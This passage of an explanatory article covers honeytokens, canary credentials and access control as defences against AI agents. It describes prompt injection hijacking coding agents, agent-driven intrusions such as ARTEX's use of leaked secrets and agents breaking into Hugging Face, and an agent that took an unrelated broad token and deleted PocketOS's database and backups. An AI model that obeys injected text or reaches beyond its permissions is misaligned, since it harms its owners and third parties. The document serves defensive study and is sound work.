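# Honeytokens and tripwires for AI agents, and how they work beside prevention

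## Agents, credentials and decoys

A honeytoken is planted data that no legitimate task needs, such as a fake password, an invented customer record or a cloud key that grants no access. Any use of it suggests misuse and triggers an immediate alert to whoever planted it. Security teams have set such traps since the 1980s, first for human intruders and prying employees. They now also set them for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, often with their own credentials.

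Honeytokens are a form of detection, which includes any measure that reveals an action or an attempt, whether or not the rules permitted it. Prevention includes any measure that stops an action from happening or succeeding. Its most familiar form is access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine in advance whether an identity may perform an action. A honeytoken doesn't stop an action by itself, but it can reveal one when prevention has failed or when the rules allowed something nobody wanted.

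### A coding agent and its keys

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that runs some of its output as commands. The program returns the result of each command to the model as new text, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the task is complete or somebody stops it.

A coding agent on a software developer's laptop might work through a shell, a text interface for running almost any program on the machine. It might also have access to a code repository, which stores the project's source files and their earlier versions, and to an account with a cloud provider, whose computers run the finished software. If the developer asks it to repair a failing test and put the result on a staging server, a rehearsal copy of the real service, the agent reads the source, edits two files, runs the test,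 sends the change to the repository and calls the cloud provider to start the new version. These are ordinary actions for a coding agent. Elastic, which sells security software, describes coding agents that routinely open shells, call outside services, edit files and install helper programs.

The repository and the cloud account sit on other companies' machines, which identify users by credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity to a system. The agent therefore needs a token for the repository and a key for the cloud account, or it needs to run where the developer's own credentials are already stored in files that the shell can open. According to Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, coding agents on engineers' laptops run with real cloud credentials and read everything they can reach. Such credentials are worth stealing because they may give access to source code,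 stored data and computing infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

Suppose the security team adds another file to the laptop, named credentials.legacy to look like a forgotten backup. (The name comes from Zeltser's practical guide, *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*.) The key inside looks real but opens nothing, and any attempt to use it alerts the team.

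### Three cases

An outsider may use an agent to break into someone else's system. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes one such intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in early November 2026. The agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking systems to find their weaknesses). It searched public code on GitHub, a code-hosting site, found an application's secret, and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was pulling data from a cloud vault for keys and secrets. One batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface. The agent corrected them without human help and got through about 28 seconds later.

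The same article describes a test by GitGuardian, which sells honeytokens and so has an interest in the result. Its researchers hid nine credentials in the configuration files, side branches and old revisions of a simulated repository, and set an ARTEX agent to work on it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials. The underlying model then declined to use what it had found, so the test is evidence only about discovery. Still, an agent that tries every key it finds will eventually try a fake, and the owner then learns that there is an intruder and which address the attempt came from. Decoy systems can collect more information. Amazon runs a worldwide network of them called MadPot. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports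 that in November 2026 MadPot captured requests in which ARTEX agents had included their own operating memory, which named hundreds of targets.

In the second case, one's own agent pursues someone else's goal. A model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text, without a firm boundary between them. Prompt injection exploits this by putting text in that material that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. The coding agent faces this risk whenever it opens code that a stranger wrote. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has published a working attack in which text in third-party code led Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run an attacker's commands. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) cites a December 2025 warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders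 can at best hope to make prompt injection less likely or less harmful.

A hijacked agent uses its owner's name and keys, so its requests may pass permission checks. But the attacker usually has to write the instructions without knowing which files on the laptop matter. An agent told to "find the credentials and send them here" will collect the decoy file credentials.legacy along with the real ones, and the alert comes when the attacker tries the fake key. The defender can get an alert sooner by monitoring the agent's output. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a system that plants honeytokens among the real credentials an agent can see and checks the agent's output for them.

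The third case involved no attacker. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched unrelated files, found a token with broad permissions and used it to delete the database and its backups in nine seconds. In heise's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane says the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and had no warning that the token could also delete stored data.

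A fake key in one of those unrelated files could have revealed the search if the agent had tried it before, or in addition to, the real token. The alert probably would not have saved the database, because nobody can read an alert and act on it in nine seconds. A fake key would have been more likely to help if the same agent had searched for keys earlier, when less damage was at stake, and the alert had led someone to move the real token.

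One event can fall under two of these headings. In July 2026 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec's summary of the company's account, the agents gained administrator control over several internal clusters in under 13 hours and used a stolen key to join devices to the company's private network. OpenAI, in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, found that a swarm of its own agents had likely done it. Hugging Face was therefore facing an outsider's agents, while OpenAI was dealing with its own agents going out of bounds.

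A decoy does not distinguish between these cases either. Tracebit presents this as an advantage, because the alert fires whether the agent followed hostile text or merely had more access than it needed. That is reasonable for raising an alert, but someone still has to identify the cause afterwards, because removing an intruder, finding a poisoned document and revoking a key from one's own agent are different tasks.

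### Honeypots, honeytokens and tripwires

A decoy is anything planted so that only someone or something acting out of bounds would touch it. The oldest technical term for a decoy is honeypot, which the security researcher Lance Spitzner defined as a "resource whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". In *Honeypots* (2003), he meant this definition to cover more than computers, but the word now usually refers to a decoy system or service, such as a false login server. A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a file, record, address or credential.

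A canary credential is a honeytoken in the form of a credential that grants nothing useful and raises an alert when used. The file on the laptop holds one. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos used canary credentials to find out what happens to the text that customers send to AI companies. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing unique fake secrets and web addresses. Thieves took a couple of hundred of the fake cloud keys, tested some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. Dragos concluded that data from at least three AI providers had leaked.

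A canary string is a unique marker placed in text so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. The defender detects the leak by searching for the string where leaked text might appear, so the string does not have to look like a key and nobody has to use it. For example, a company can put an invented card number in a customer database and have a sensor search network traffic for those digits.

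"Tripwire" is the broadest of these terms. It can mean any of the decoys above, or a fixed rule that raises an alert when an action breaks it, such as a rule that the coding agent must never install a program that starts automatically at login. Elastic investigated an alert from the second kind of tripwire on a Mac with no decoys, where shells running under Claude Code had opened a tunnel to the outside and installed such a program.

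A planted object triggers an alert only when something touches it, so it misses an agent that goes straight to the real database. A rule can cover the real database, but there are sometimes good reasons for the actions it forbids, and Elastic concedes that the ordinary work of coding agents can look a lot like an attack. A rule's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how well its author foresaw normal work, whereas an alert from a decoy is convincing because the decoy has no legitimate use.

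### From Berkeley to honeywords

Both kinds of tripwire appear in an account from 1988. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, spent most of a year following an intruder who had broken in by August 1986. Stoll and his colleagues chose to let him continue while they printed everything he typed. One of their tripwires was a rule on actions, under which machines watched the incoming lines for the names of accounts they knew he had stolen and paged an operator when one appeared. But the intruder never stayed connected for long, and telephone technicians could trace him only as far as a German city.

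*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Stoll's group used decoy files to keep a German intruder connected long enough to trace his call. They invented several files about computer support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, and set alarms to show who read them. Only the files' owner and the system manager had permission to open them, but the intruder had acquired a system manager's privileges. He spent more than an hour reading while the technicians finished the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a nonexistent secretary, asking to join the mailing list mentioned in the files. Stoll's group then knew that the intruder had passed the material on.

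The word "honeytoken" came fifteen years after the article, on 21 February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros asked on a security mailing list why people used only computers and networks as honeypots, when accounts and documents would also work. He proposed the term for information that should not be moving over a network, so that its appearance there means something is wrong. Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded the message to a second list. That July he published a longer article, and Symantec (2003) hosts an updated version. His main example is a hospital database with hundreds of authorised users, where it is hard to say who may properly look at which patient. The hospital adds a record for a fictitious patient named John F. Kennedy. An employee who opens it is most likely looking through records without a proper reason.

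Spitzner saw honeytokens mainly as a measure against insiders, people who have legitimate access but may misuse it. A user's own coding agent fits that description rather well, whether or not it has been hijacked.

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes adding decoys to the password file itself. For each user, the file holds scrambled versions of, say, twenty passwords, only one of them real, and a separate server records which one. A thief who steals the file and unscrambles the passwords cannot tell the real one from the nineteen "honeywords", and a login with any honeyword sets off an alarm. If the false passwords are as plausible as the real one, a thief who tries one of the twenty at random has a 5% chance of picking correctly.

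Decoys nonetheless remained optional for most organisations. *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, a November 2026 essay by a long-standing enthusiast, notes that larger firms bought several specialist vendors in 2021 and 2022. The essay attributes the current revival to AI, mostly because attacks have become faster, but doubts that decoys will become standard.

### Why a touch is supposed to mean something

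All of these devices assume that legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy. If that holds, false alarms (alerts raised by legitimate activity) should be rare, and a security team can take each alert seriously. Spitzner wrote in 2003 that a touch was "most likely" unauthorised but might come from a confused employee, so other tools would have to determine the person's intent. More recent statements tend to be less cautious. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating convincing honeytokens, calls any interaction with a decoy an "unambiguous policy violation". Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), a presentation of GitGuardian's honeytokens, treats any use of a decoy credential as an intrusion and describes the false-alarm rate as near zero.

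An owner's own agent can set off a decoy, sometimes simply because of how it is set up. Coding agents commonly connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), using a configuration file that lists the servers offering those tools, and a defender can add a false server to that list. *One for all the models out there!* (2026), from the decoy vendor Thinkst, announces a decoy of this type and recommends it for catching both attackers and the "overly-curious agent". But the owner's agent reads the same list. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* warns that this agent will connect to the false server and set off the alarm in every session unless the owner disables that entry for it.

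A setting can fix that. It is harder to fix an agent that comes across a fake key during proper work and tries it. A legitimate agent did this in one experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), which set out to test the assumption. Researchers who build tests for agents already define the honeytoken a little differently. *AgentLSD* (2026) defines it as an object the agent does not need to solve its task, and does not specify who may touch it or why.

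Using a fake key as a tripwire has traditionally relied on the assumptions that no task requires the key and that anyone who doesn't need it will leave it alone. Whoever plants the key can ensure the first, but the second was always a guess about people, though a fairly good one. A coding agent investigating a failed login may open every file with "credentials" in its name within a few seconds and try what it finds, because its user asked it to get the login working.

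## What access control decides and what detection shows

Suppose the coding agent has repaired the failing test and now asks the cloud provider to start the new version on the staging server. Its request names an operation and a server, and the agent's program signs it with the cloud key on the laptop. The provider authenticates the request by checking the signature and identifying whose key produced it. It then decides whether to authorise the request by looking up whether that identity may start programs on that server. If so, the provider starts the new version.

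*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term "principal" for an identity that can hold permissions, and describes it as "the unit of accountability". Here the principal is the developer's cloud account. The developer and the agent use the same key, so the provider can't tell which of them sent a request. The provider also never sees the conversation behind it. It decides based on the identity, the operation, the target and a set of rules.

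The provider also records the request's time, identity, operation, network address and outcome. A monitoring program sends an alert if the record involves a listed decoy, matches a fixed rule or departs from the account's usual behaviour. The server has usually started by then, but detection can use facts that nobody had when the provider authorised the request, such as its result, the requests before and after it, records from other machines, or the developer's remark the next day that she never asked for it. The provider records refused requests too, so detection also covers failed attempts.

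### Locks and records

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles underlie most access control. Under least privilege, every program and user has only the permissions that the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or a break-in. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious even of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. For the coding agent, least privilege would mean a key that can start programs on the staging server and do nothing else. PocketOS lost its database through a token that allowed far more than its purpose required.

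The same paper describes compromise recording, in which a mechanism reliably records a breach instead of preventing it. One example is a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers but will damage the cabinet, and the owner will notice. Recording can also be enough for a tactical plan, because its owners can replace it once they know someone has seen it. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the idea suited computers poorly, because copying a file usually breaks nothing and a clever intruder can erase the record of having done it.

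A footnote mentions Hollingsworth's suggestion to secretly build in what look like exploitable errors and monitor who tries to exploit them. The paper sets this aside as counterintelligence, but the idea is recognisably a tripwire, proposed more than a decade before Stoll's fake missile-defence files.

Keeping records out of an intruder's reach partly answers their objection that records can be erased. Stoll printed the intruder's typing on paper, and the cloud provider holds the record of a canary credential's use, where someone who controls only the laptop can't reach it. The example of the tactical plan also suggests that a record of a theft is good enough when the owner can replace what was stolen. This applies to a key but not to a list of customers, because nobody can recall a copy.

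In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson (2004) argues that computer security is poor mainly because it is expensive to set up and a nuisance to run. He observes that most houses are easy to break into and that locks discourage only casual burglars. The expected punishment, meaning its severity multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is what keeps burglary down. He concludes that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention. He also lists auditing beside authentication and authorisation as the "gold standard" of security.

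The risk of arrest might deter a criminal who runs an ARTEX agent, if investigators have a reasonable chance of finding him, but nobody can fine or imprison the agent itself. When a company's own agent oversteps, the record is useful because it shows the company which permission to withdraw.

Lampson also observed that permissions tend to grow, because people with too little access can't do their work and complain immediately, while excess access goes unnoticed until an audit or an attack. The same observation applies to agents with little adjustment.

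### Permitted and intended

A permission is a guess, made in advance, about what its owner will want, so it can allow an unwanted action or block a wanted one. In the table below, "intended" means that the developer wanted the action or would have approved it.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | The agent starts the repaired version on the staging server. | The agent may read a customer file and may send email. Text hidden in a downloaded package tells it to mail the file to a stranger, and it does. |
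| **Not permitted** | The company has moved staging to a new server that the key does not cover, so the provider refuses a legitimate request. | The hidden text tells the agent to copy the production database, which its key cannot open. The provider refuses. |

The wrongly refused request wastes time, but the developer will hear about it and can fix the key. The refused copy of the database does no harm and leaves a useful record. The mailed customer file is the difficult case, because every check was correct under the rules. The PocketOS deletion belongs in the same cell, although nobody attacked the company.

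This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

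Hardy argues that the compiler was acting with authority from two parties and had no way to keep them apart. It should have used Tymshare's permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output. He rejects having the compiler inspect file names, because users sometimes have good reasons to name a file in another directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. He proposes capabilities instead, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and grant access to it. A user who wants output in a certain file gives the compiler a ticket for that file, so a user without a ticket for the billing file can't direct output there.

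### Why agents make the problem larger

The coding agent is also a deputy, because it acts with the developer's authority while reading text from strangers who have none. Hardy could separate the user's permissions from the compiler's own, but a language model receives all its text in a single stream that has no such separation.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took up Hardy's term in a December 2025 warning about prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can fix that flaw at its root with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the form's contents, so the database never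 interprets those contents as a command. A language model makes no such separation and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and advises readers to beware of products that claim to stop it.

He recommends designing the system assuming that an attacker can direct the model. Ordinary code, rather than another model, should limit what the system can do. He also endorses an "attractively simple" idea from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. If the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong tool. He recommends monitoring as well, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts, and failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

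The rule about dropping privileges is sound, but it would make the coding agent much less useful. After opening a stranger's package, the agent could not use the developer's cloud key while the package's text remained in its context. Yet the developer mostly wants the agent to read other people's code and then deploy the result.

Open-ended tasks also encourage broad permissions. Least privilege requires someone to specify in advance what a job needs, which was feasible for a compiler. An instruction such as "Get the test working and put it on staging" does not specify which files, programs and services the agent will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy that permits every task is too loose to block attacks, while one written for a single task is too tight for any other. An administrator who has to choose between them will probably choose the loose one, for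 Lampson's reason.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and halting the program when the next step would violate the policy. Let σ stand for one run of the program, a sequence of steps, and let p(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy satisfies three conditions.

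1. The policy judges each run by itself. A system complies if p(σ) holds for every run σ that it can produce.
2. Nothing that happens later can excuse a violation. If a partial run τ fails, then τ followed by any continuation also fails.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. If p(σ) is false, there is some number i such that the first i steps of σ already fail.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. Information flow control is not, because whether an email reveals a secret depends on whether the email would have been different if the secret had been different. The monitor can't check this because it observes only the current run, not other possible runs.

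A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after reading any file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and halts the program if it then tries to send a message. This rule would have stopped the coding agent from mailing out the customer file, but also from sending its repaired code to the repository, since it had to read the code first.

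The agent's steps may also reveal nothing about what the developer intended. Sending the same email with the same attachment is proper if the developer asked for it, but theft if a stranger did. A monitor can distinguish the two only if its policy includes the task or tracks where each instruction came from.

Schneider also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and can stop the program. He warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and that the rule works only if its author has found them all. An agent with a shell has many ways to send one. A monitor can also observe some things it can never stop, such as the passing of time.

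Detection does not require the power to block anything, and a planted marker helps detect information flow. If a canary string planted in the customer file turns up in an outgoing email, text from the file has almost certainly leaked, and we can tell this without considering what would have happened in other runs. This check would miss an email that paraphrased the customer records and left out the string.

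### Permissions for a single task

The strongest case for prevention comes from designs that fit an agent's permissions to each task. Researchers usually test these designs in *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces where an agent does jobs such as paying bills while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.

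CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the plan already exists. The instruction could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter checks those labels against a policy before each tool call.

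Progent keeps a single agent and checks each of its tool calls against a policy. The policy lists the permitted calls and arguments, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the work proceeds. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy must then expand to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the policy narrows to allow posting only to that account. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Progent blocks the attempt because no rule allows sending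 email.

Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. It applies a narrower policy automatically, but a broader one needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen beforehand. A fooled model can therefore request more permissions but can't grant them. In the Progent paper's tests on AgentDojo, the system cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

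Papers disagree about how much ordinary work these designs prevent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls the loss "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

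*Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a much larger loss. It reports that CaMeL completed 31.0% of tasks and blocked 99.3% of attacks, taking about 27 seconds per run compared with about 4 for Progent. In the same paper, Progent completed 93.7% of tasks and blocked 88.4% of attacks on one benchmark, and completed 69.2% and blocked 97.7% on another. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) reports a smaller loss for its own design, in which a separate program carries out only the exact request that a policy has approved. On AgentDojo, this design cut attack success from 31.5% to 0.64%, but also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 70.1% to 60.8%.

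Agent-Sentry's developers had a reason to want CaMeL's utility to look low, and they may not have configured it as its designers would. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also reran CaMeL, reports a "utility collapse" when CaMeL's policies are on. With the policies off, 138 of 141 injections in one category got through. CaMeL's security seems real, but it has probably made agents less useful so far.

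One drawback of this design is that a plan written before anyone has read the material can't easily handle a request to do whatever Alice's email says. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that when the privileged model, which writes the plan, was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, it wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file contained, one tool at a time. Without policy checks, the loop also carried out the attacker's instructions.

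The same paper traces one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation to a similar cause, in which the user had let a document direct a payment. CaMeL's threat model excludes such attacks. Four independent systems remained open to much the same attacks, and the paper takes this as a limit on what tracking information flow can achieve. That seems right, because if the user lets a document decide where the money goes, knowing that the answer came from the document does not help.

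Progent guarantees that an agent's permissions won't grow without approval, but not that the initial permissions were right. In the example, the agent may post any text to the user's Slack account, so an injected message could still falsify the summary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent does not cover attacks on an agent's text output and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

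*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into rules on tool calls, shows that harmful actions can get through even when the rules are enforced correctly. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% and 44.1% of the time against the two models tested without defenses. With the rules in place, no attack succeeded by the benchmark's measure, but injected payments to the user's existing payees still went through. In nine of the office-work cases, one model carried out deletions that the attacker had ordered. That model also emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, which the written policy did not forbid.

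Tighter rules may stop more attacks, but they can also block legitimate actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict list of approved payees on two current models, using 20 banking cases per condition. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the gateway refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Neither model had let an attack succeed even without the gateway. This is encouraging for newer models, but the test was small and used one standard attack, and a determined attacker would try others.

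### Where prevention and detection meet

The same rule can be used for prevention or detection. For example, a monitor can enforce the rule against installing programs that start automatically at login by checking each command before it runs and refusing those that break the rule, or it can read the log afterwards and alert someone to violations. A mistaken refusal stops the developer's work, while a mistaken alert takes up someone's attention, so an organisation may reasonably alert on actions that it would not risk blocking. Progent's approval step falls between prevention and detection, because the call waits while someone decides whether to allow it.

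Refusals are also evidence of attacks. When Progent blocks the order to forward the inbox, the agent receives an error and carries on with the summary. Unless someone logs the refusal and reads the log, the user may never learn that the inbox contains an attack, and the next agent to read the inbox might have looser permissions.

A canary credential uses access control for detection. The cloud provider recognises the key as belonging to an identity that the security team created, so authentication succeeds. That identity has no useful permissions, so authorisation fails, and the record of the failure triggers the alert. This is useful because a hijacked agent is permitted to search the laptop, and its file reads may look normal in a log. If the agent or its attacker then tries the planted key, the refused request is much easier to notice.

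## How a canary credential works, from planting to alert

The cloud provider must issue the key in credentials.legacy. If the security team typed a random string in the right format, a thief who tried it would get an error, but the attempt would not be tied to any account, so the team would never learn about it. The team therefore creates an identity at the provider, gives it no useful permissions and has the provider issue a key for it.

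Rapid7 (2016), a security company, published instructions for creating a canary credential on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud service. The new identity gets no permissions. The more cautious version puts the identity in a dummy account separate from the company's real one, so that a mistake in its permissions exposes nothing of value. Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, describe SPACECRAB, a tool they built at the software company Atlassian to produce canary keys in bulk. SPACECRAB gives every key a policy that denies every action on every resource.

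Each key should go to only one place. If two hundred laptops held the same fake key, the team would have to examine all of them after an alert. Giving each laptop its own key, and recording which key went where, lets the team trace an alert to one laptop. *Canarytokens' new member* (2017), which introduced the decoy vendor Thinkst's AWS keys, advises users to attach a unique reminder to each. SPACECRAB's database has two fields for this purpose, Location and Owner. Bourke and Grzelak define the owner as "whose problem is it if this token is ever used".

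The supply of keys is rarely a problem. According to Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, one AWS account can hold 5,000 users with two active keys each, for a total of 10,000. AWS also issues effectively unlimited short-lived credentials, valid for up to 36 hours, but a program has to replace each one before it expires.

Keeping the keys in place takes more work. Developers come and go, administrators wipe laptops, and people delete files they don't recognise. GitGuardian, presenting its honeytokens in Help Net Security, argues that a decoy that disappears unnoticed is worse than none, because the team believes the laptop is still covered. Its system replaces missing decoys through the company's device-management software. Automated builds need another method because they often run on temporary machines. tl;dr sec's *#329*, a newsletter issue from May 2026, describes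 a free Tracebit program that plants canary credentials at the start of every build. An alert then identifies the repository, the job and the exact version of the code.

### From log entry to alert

Suppose a thief copies credentials.legacy and uses the key to request a list of the company's stored files. AWS refuses the request, and the thief sees only an ordinary error. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records the attempt, the key's identifier and the name sent by the thief's software. In SPACECRAB, a small program searches each new log file for identifiers from the database. When it finds one, it adds the Location and Owner to the record and emails or pages somebody.

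Rapid7's instructions raise the alert when a request fails, but a thief can test a key with a request that succeeds. The AWS request GetCallerIdentity returns the account and identity that a key belongs to, and thieves use it to check whether a key is live. hrbrmstr, a researcher who runs decoy servers, recorded this request succeeding with keys whose policy denied everything else (*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, 2026). A monitor that looks only for failures would miss a thief who tried nothing further, so it is safer to alert on any request that uses the key's identifier, whether or not it succeeds.

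The alert can't fire until the log entry arrives. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers an entry an average of about five minutes after the request, but AWS doesn't guarantee this. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today*, measured a week of events in the accounts of his company, Tracebit, and found an average delay of about two and a half minutes. Around 99% arrived within just over five minutes and fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten, but the slowest took over 16 hours.

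In a part of the system with very little activity, nearly every entry took five minutes. Cox infers that AWS starts a five-minute timer at the first event and writes out everything it has collected when the timer ends. An account that holds only decoys has very little activity, so its owner will probably wait the full five minutes. Any automatic revocation can't start before then. *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, in the documentation for Thinkst's free Canarytokens service, warns of a delay of 2 to 30 minutes.

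CloudTrail may also fail to record a use of the key. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a backup check that uses an AWS report of when each key was last used. Thinkst can generate this report only once every four hours. The report gives the time and the service, but not the action or the thief's IP address, so it shows little more than that someone has the key.

### What each kind of honeytoken reports

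A canary credential in an ordinary file raises no alert when someone reads the file. Some other honeytokens react earlier.

| Honeytoken | What raises the alert | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Canary credential in a file | Someone tries the key at the provider | Someone copies the file and never tries the key |
| Web address | A program fetches the page | Someone reads the address without following it |
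| Hostname, such as that of an invented database | A program looks up the name | Someone reads the name without trying to connect |
| Word or PDF document | Someone opens it in a program that loads a hidden link | A program extracts the text and ignores the link |
| Secret in a cloud vault | Someone requests it from the vault | Someone passes over it and takes a real secret |

*Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* rates web addresses as the noisiest of these, because people click on links, and build machines and indexing programs fetch any address they find. Defenders can also put a fake hostname in a configuration file as the address of a database. The alert comes when the attacker's software looks up the name, before it can try to connect to the nonexistent database.

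Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes decoys in the customer's own cloud account, including fake tables, storage buckets, message queues and stored secrets. A program can usually open a file on a laptop without leaving a record, but it has to request a secret from a vault, and the cloud provider can log that request. An alert can therefore be triggered when a thief retrieves the secret, even if they never try to use it.

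The security team could instead set the laptop to record every program that opens credentials.legacy, which would reveal a hijacked agent sooner. But backup programs, virus scanners and search tools also open files, as does a coding agent searching a folder for a word. Using a key requires taking it out of the file and sending the provider a signed request, which few programs do by accident. Waiting for that request delays the alert but produces fewer false alarms.

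### Copied but never tried

GitGuardian acknowledges in its Help Net Security presentation that its honeytokens detect the use of a key, not its theft. If a thief copies credentials.legacy but never uses the key, the security team gets no alert.

In an experiment, Bourke and Grzelak published canary keys on little-known hosting sites every half hour for about a week. On a code-hosting service, thieves tried 82% of the keys, all within seconds of the 30-minute mark, which suggests that a program was finding them through the site's search results. On a site for sharing snippets of text, thieves tried only 9% during the week, and the first attempt came after 12 hours. But each snippet drew about 60 views within minutes, so Bourke and Grzelak think someone had almost certainly copied the keys straight away. If they are right, an owner who assumed that a quiet week meant nobody had the key would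 have been wrong for about nine in ten of the keys on that site.

Those figures date from 2018, and thieves are now often faster. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), from the small independent blog CyberDesserts, timed seven thefts of canary keys from a decoy AI server. In six of them, someone first tried to use the key about 30 to 105 seconds after the theft, and in the seventh, after 37 minutes. Some attempts came from machines that had never contacted the decoy server, so somebody must have passed the key on, and only the alert on that key connected those machines to the theft. Such timings cover only the keys that someone tried, so they can't show how many stolen keys stayed unused.

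### What makes a decoy believable

GitGuardian claims that credential-stealing software is much less discerning than the attackers decoy designers imagine, and that a decoy mostly needs to match what this software collects. That is plausible for a program with a fixed list of places to look, but an AI agent can also read the files around a decoy and might notice that nothing refers to it.

Thieves can recognise some widely used decoys without trying them, and there are free programs that do this. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends that defenders who expect a skilled attacker host the alert service themselves, or at least surround the decoy with realistic content. GitGuardian says the credential types it is adding will have random identifiers that reveal nothing about the owner.

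*PHANTOM* concentrates on the surroundings. Its generator starts from a profile of an organisation, which lists such things as its domain, services, database and cloud region, and works these names into every part of the decoy. For an invented payments company with the domain payflow.io, a fake key might come with the identity name payflow_payments_api_deploy, where a template would have put a generic administrator. The paper scores each decoy *c* with a weighted average:

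B(c) = 0.20 S_v + 0.30 S_c + 0.20 S_n + 0.30 S_h

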